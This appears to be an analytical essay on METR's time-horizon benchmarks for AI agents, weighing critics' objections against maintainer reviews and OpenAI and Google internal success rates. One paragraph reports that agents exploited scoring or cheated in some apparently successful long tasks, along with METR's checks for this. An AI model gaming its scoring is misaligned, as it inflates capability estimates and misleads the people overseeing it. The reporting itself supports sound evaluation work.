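METR was already testing agents on longer work outside the graph. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with Epoch, another AI research group. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Recreating a program is a convenient test because the original shows what the copy should do.

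The report draws the same distinction more generally. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as finding security flaws or making software faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR based these findings on several benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from AI companies about how they use agents internally. One challenge was to break into METR's own systems, and another was to work out how to imitate sunlight.

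Longer tasks also brought more trouble with cheating. METR found that agents had exploited the scoring or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks. METR checks the attempts used for its graph with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. If they miss some cheating, METR will overestimate the model's time horizon. This could affect the trend, because a missed cheat on a very long task raises the estimate much more than one on a task the model would probably have passed anyway.

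### The November update

METR acknowledges the measurement problem in the full title of its November 20, 2026 update, where it writes that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models' abilities that could help speed up AI research. Kinniment, a METR researcher, also ran the messiness experiments on the original tasks.

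Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

Continued growth on longer tasks makes it less likely that the trend depended on peculiarities of the first suite. It doesn't show how long the tasks take people, particularly if METR estimated the lengths of the longest ones.

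The judgment tasks bear more directly on Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks leave out much of what engineers do, because they include work that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then assessed. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That result is less clear-cut than a failed programming test because it depends on whose opinion of the arguments METR accepts as the standard.

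Newsroom America's report of the result on evaluation design seems contradictory. It says that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If the bar were usefulness to METR, a model above it should have produced at least one useful design. Both statements could be true if the bar is lower, for example if a design can be competent without being worth running. They could also both be true if "borderline" means that METR's staff were unsure.

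The models improved over the year, but METR's staff still had no use for the designs. This somewhat supports Witkin's view that success on METR's usual tasks overstates what AI can do in a job. But it doesn't show that progress on judgment is slow, because nobody can calculate a growth rate from two verbal ratings. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

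### Witkin's charges, one by one

| Charge | What has changed since Time Horizon 1.0 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are unlike engineers' work | METR added open-ended tasks and tasks requiring judgment | Partly fixed |
| Models may have memorized public solutions | METR measured horizons without its public tasks | Remains, but looks minor for most models |
| The human times are unreliable and too long | METR revised 26 times, but the share of estimated times in Time Horizon 1.1 rose from about 12% to 29% | Worse |
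| Errors vary with task length | In Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated most of the long tasks and timed people on most of the short ones | Worse |
| The error bars leave out errors in the human times | Time Horizon 1.1 still used the same kind of bootstrap | Remains |
| METR's publicity misled readers | METR's results page explains the limits of the measure | Mostly fixed |

METR opened a new results page in February 2026, a few weeks after Transformer published the essay. There, METR defines a horizon as the task length at which an AI is "predicted to succeed with a given level of reliability", which addresses Witkin's objection to "can complete". METR also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Not everyone who sees the graph sees these explanations, and Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted the original.

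The page also partly addresses the criticism of the human times. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible, and the baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. This makes deliberate dawdling somewhat less likely, but the instruction to hurry may have little effect when baseliners earn more for each extra hour.

In a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, the outside analyst ErnestScribbler estimated how much the error bars leave out by carrying uncertainty about the human times through to the horizons and the growth rate. The horizons' intervals became 14% wider, and every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer. If all the human times shared an error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor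 of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data to test it. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If so, its recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier ones. Horizons would then have grown faster than the graph shows, which is the opposite of the error Witkin expects.

The estimated times are the most serious problem that Time Horizon 1.1 left unresolved. Single estimates are usually within a factor of four of measured times, so if their errors are independent, the average over 26 long tasks has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.3. Only an error shared across the estimates could make the average much less accurate.

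Between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in just under three years, or once every four and a half months. If METR's estimates for the tasks that determine the later horizon were twice the true lengths, the horizon would have doubled only 6.7 times, or once every 5.2 months. If the estimates were four times the true lengths, the doubling time would be about six months. Growth would still be fast, but most of the apparent speed-up over METR's original seven-month trend would disappear. METR could check for such an error by paying specialists to attempt a random sample of the long tasks whose times it has only estimated.

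## What records of real work show

Even perfectly accurate measurements of how long tasks take humans would not show how much of an engineer's job AI can do, and Witkin thinks the graph misleads people about this. Better evidence comes from the judgments of people who decide whether AI-written code is good enough to use, and from AI companies' records of how often agents finish the work staff give them.

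METR itself calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work. Epoch AI gave an everyday example of the difference soon after the graph came out in 2025. Models could already write a reasonable email faster than any person, but people still wrote their own. A model asked to answer a message about a possible job has no information about whether its user wants the job or when they are free. The reply takes a person only a few minutes to write, but it depends on things they learned elsewhere.

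### Would maintainers accept the code?

On SWE-bench Verified, an AI solves an issue if its code passes a set of tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), researchers asked whether the people in charge of the projects would have used the code. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers merge it if they accept it.)

Four maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI. METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's own tests as a rejection, which seems fair, since the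 maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The Decoder reported the main result under the title *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, but the maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human patches. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

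METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests on just under 58% of issues. Maintainers would have merged about 23%, or a little over 33% after the correction, which is still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what the models can do, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review.

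METR then calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts:

| Model | Horizon if tests decide | Horizon if maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is six or seven times as long when its work is judged by the tests rather than the maintainers. METR is confident only that the gap is large, because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and the shortest horizons involve extrapolation. Strict reviewing may also explain part of the gap. METR doesn't mention the 68% correction in its account of the calculation. Without that correction, a model's work would have to be accepted about 74% as often as human work to reach 50%.

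This finding supports Witkin's view that automatic scoring makes AI look closer to replacing engineers than it is. It adds to METR's small test on its own code, where maintainers also scored solutions by hand. METR suggests that the gap may partly explain its surprising result from early 2025, when open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. But the study only covers models up to September 2025, and none of them had a chance to respond to a reviewer's comments.

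### Inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The companies' records cover much newer models and jobs that somebody actually wanted done. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's method. An AI agent judged whether the research staff's coding agents had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

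The human times are estimates, so Witkin's complaint about guesswork applies even more here than to METR's first suite. An AI also judged success, whereas METR used scoring programs and manual checks.

OpenAI updated the figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates for agents working without human intervention:

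| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents do better with help. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, so counting those successes more than doubles the success rate compared with counting only unassisted ones.

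The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

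The two time bands are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. If the typical task in each band is near the middle on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's success curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes in October and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than those in the table.

Google DeepMind's figures are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which the company's *Model cards* page lists as updated on October 13, 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

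### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam set these internal figures against the horizons that people infer from METR's graph. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the graph badly misleads people about both the current abilities of AI and their growth. The comparison uses 80% horizons:

| Compared with the internal figure | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google |
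|---|---|---|
| METR horizon projected for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR horizon projected for the best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

Naam puts the projected horizon in the last row at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the two time bands. If Naam used the same internal figures in the first row, METR's horizon for the matching models would be between six and seven hours.

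All of these horizons are projections rather than METR measurements. Naam's figures start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The method is to find how horizons rise with ECI scores among models METR has measured, then use that relationship to convert newer models' scores into hours. Because horizons grow exponentially as the index rises, a modest error in the index or the conversion can make a projected horizon several times too long or too short.

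The 26.7-hour figure in particular looks too high. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. The best 80% horizon would have had to double every six and a half weeks to reach 26.7 hours by September 1. At METR's fastest measured rate, one doubling every 89 days, it would have reached about six hours. Six hours is about 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ratio of 33 is much more plausible than 133.

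A cruder comparison that doesn't use the index also shows much longer horizons on METR's tasks than on real work. OpenAI's March success rates imply an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6's on METR's tasks is five to six times as long. The gap is wider at 50%, where the horizons are 51 minutes and 12 hours, a factor of 14. However, this compares Anthropic's model with OpenAI's agents.

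### How much of the gap is real?

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This is a strong reason to doubt the exact ratios, especially the largest, but there is still a big gap in the March comparison, which doesn't use the ECI.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so the records from those two companies understate what the best AI can do. This could explain part of the 133 and 177, which compare each company with the best model anywhere, but not the 33 and 41, which compare each company with its own model.

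Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa therefore argues, in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents plausibly make the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. None of these figures is a time horizon. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI, and for making METR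 redact the strongest evidence in its assessment.

The third objection is that real requests may be impossible. METR had successful baselines for all but 21 of the tasks in its first suite, so few of them can have been impossible. Real requests aren't checked this way. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to implement an idea that can't work. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time.

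Under that assumption, OpenAI's October success rates on the possible tasks would be about 58% and 44%, instead of 46% and 35%. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44, and the 50% horizon from 2 hours 15 minutes to just over four hours. A correction of that size would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. The true horizons would also be longer than estimated if the AI judge often mistook successes for failures, and shorter if it often accepted bad work.

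The two sides may also be timing different people. METR's horizons are based on how long skilled outsiders take, and on METR's own code such outsiders were many times slower than the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff, a task it counts as two hours could take one of METR's baseliners most of a day. That could explain much of the gap, though, as Witkin argues, the gap would still matter to an employer thinking of replacing engineers.

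Task selection could bias the result in either direction. Staff presumably give agents jobs they expect the agents to manage, which raises internal success rates above what they would be across all research work. But METR picks tasks with complete instructions and a checkable answer, and few jobs inside a company arrive in that form. Naam credits METR with trying to fix this, citing the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

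Even so, the benchmark probably overstates the length of tasks that agents can reliably do alone at these companies by several times, and perhaps by more than ten times. If the true factor were 33, or about five doublings, and stayed constant, agents would reach any given horizon in real work almost two years after reaching it on the benchmark, assuming METR's doubling time of 131 days.

Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Staff can try an agent on many jobs at once, step in when it gets stuck and throw away the failures. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would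 take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true because an agent that can do one task may still fail at most tasks of that length. Witkin made this point in objecting to METR's use of "can complete".

### What seven months can show about growth

Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap is widening. This is hard to judge from the published success rates. They rose a lot between March and October, but how much the horizon grew depends on the curve fitted to them. The table fits METR's formula twice, first with separate slopes for March and October, then with the average of those slopes for both months.

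| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, slope may change | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, slope may change | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, one slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, one slope | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

The 50% horizon grows at close to METR's recent rate whichever method is used. The 80% horizon's doubling time could be three and a half months or more than a year and a half, depending on the method. Success rose more on the longer tasks, relative to where it started. If the method allows the slope to change, this flattens the curve and slows the growth of the 80% horizon, as Kwa had warned could happen on METR's own graph. OpenAI groups tasks into several bands, so its results on shorter tasks could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

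A change in the kind of work could also have produced some of the growth. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks shifted over the period, so staff may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring and 25% at serving code. If monitoring went from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported a rise about this large for two-to-four-hour tasks.

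METR's merge study covers a longer period, about 15 months, but has the same problem. Based on the first and last models, the horizon doubled about every four months when success meant passing tests and every seven or eight months when it meant maintainer approval. The slower rate fits Witkin's belief that real progress is slower, but it is very uncertain. Under maintainer review, GPT-5 had the same two-minute horizon as a model more than a year older, and METR's 95% interval for the difference runs from a doubling time two months shorter under maintainer review to one 158 months longer. Acceptance rates, which METR can measure more precisely, rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.
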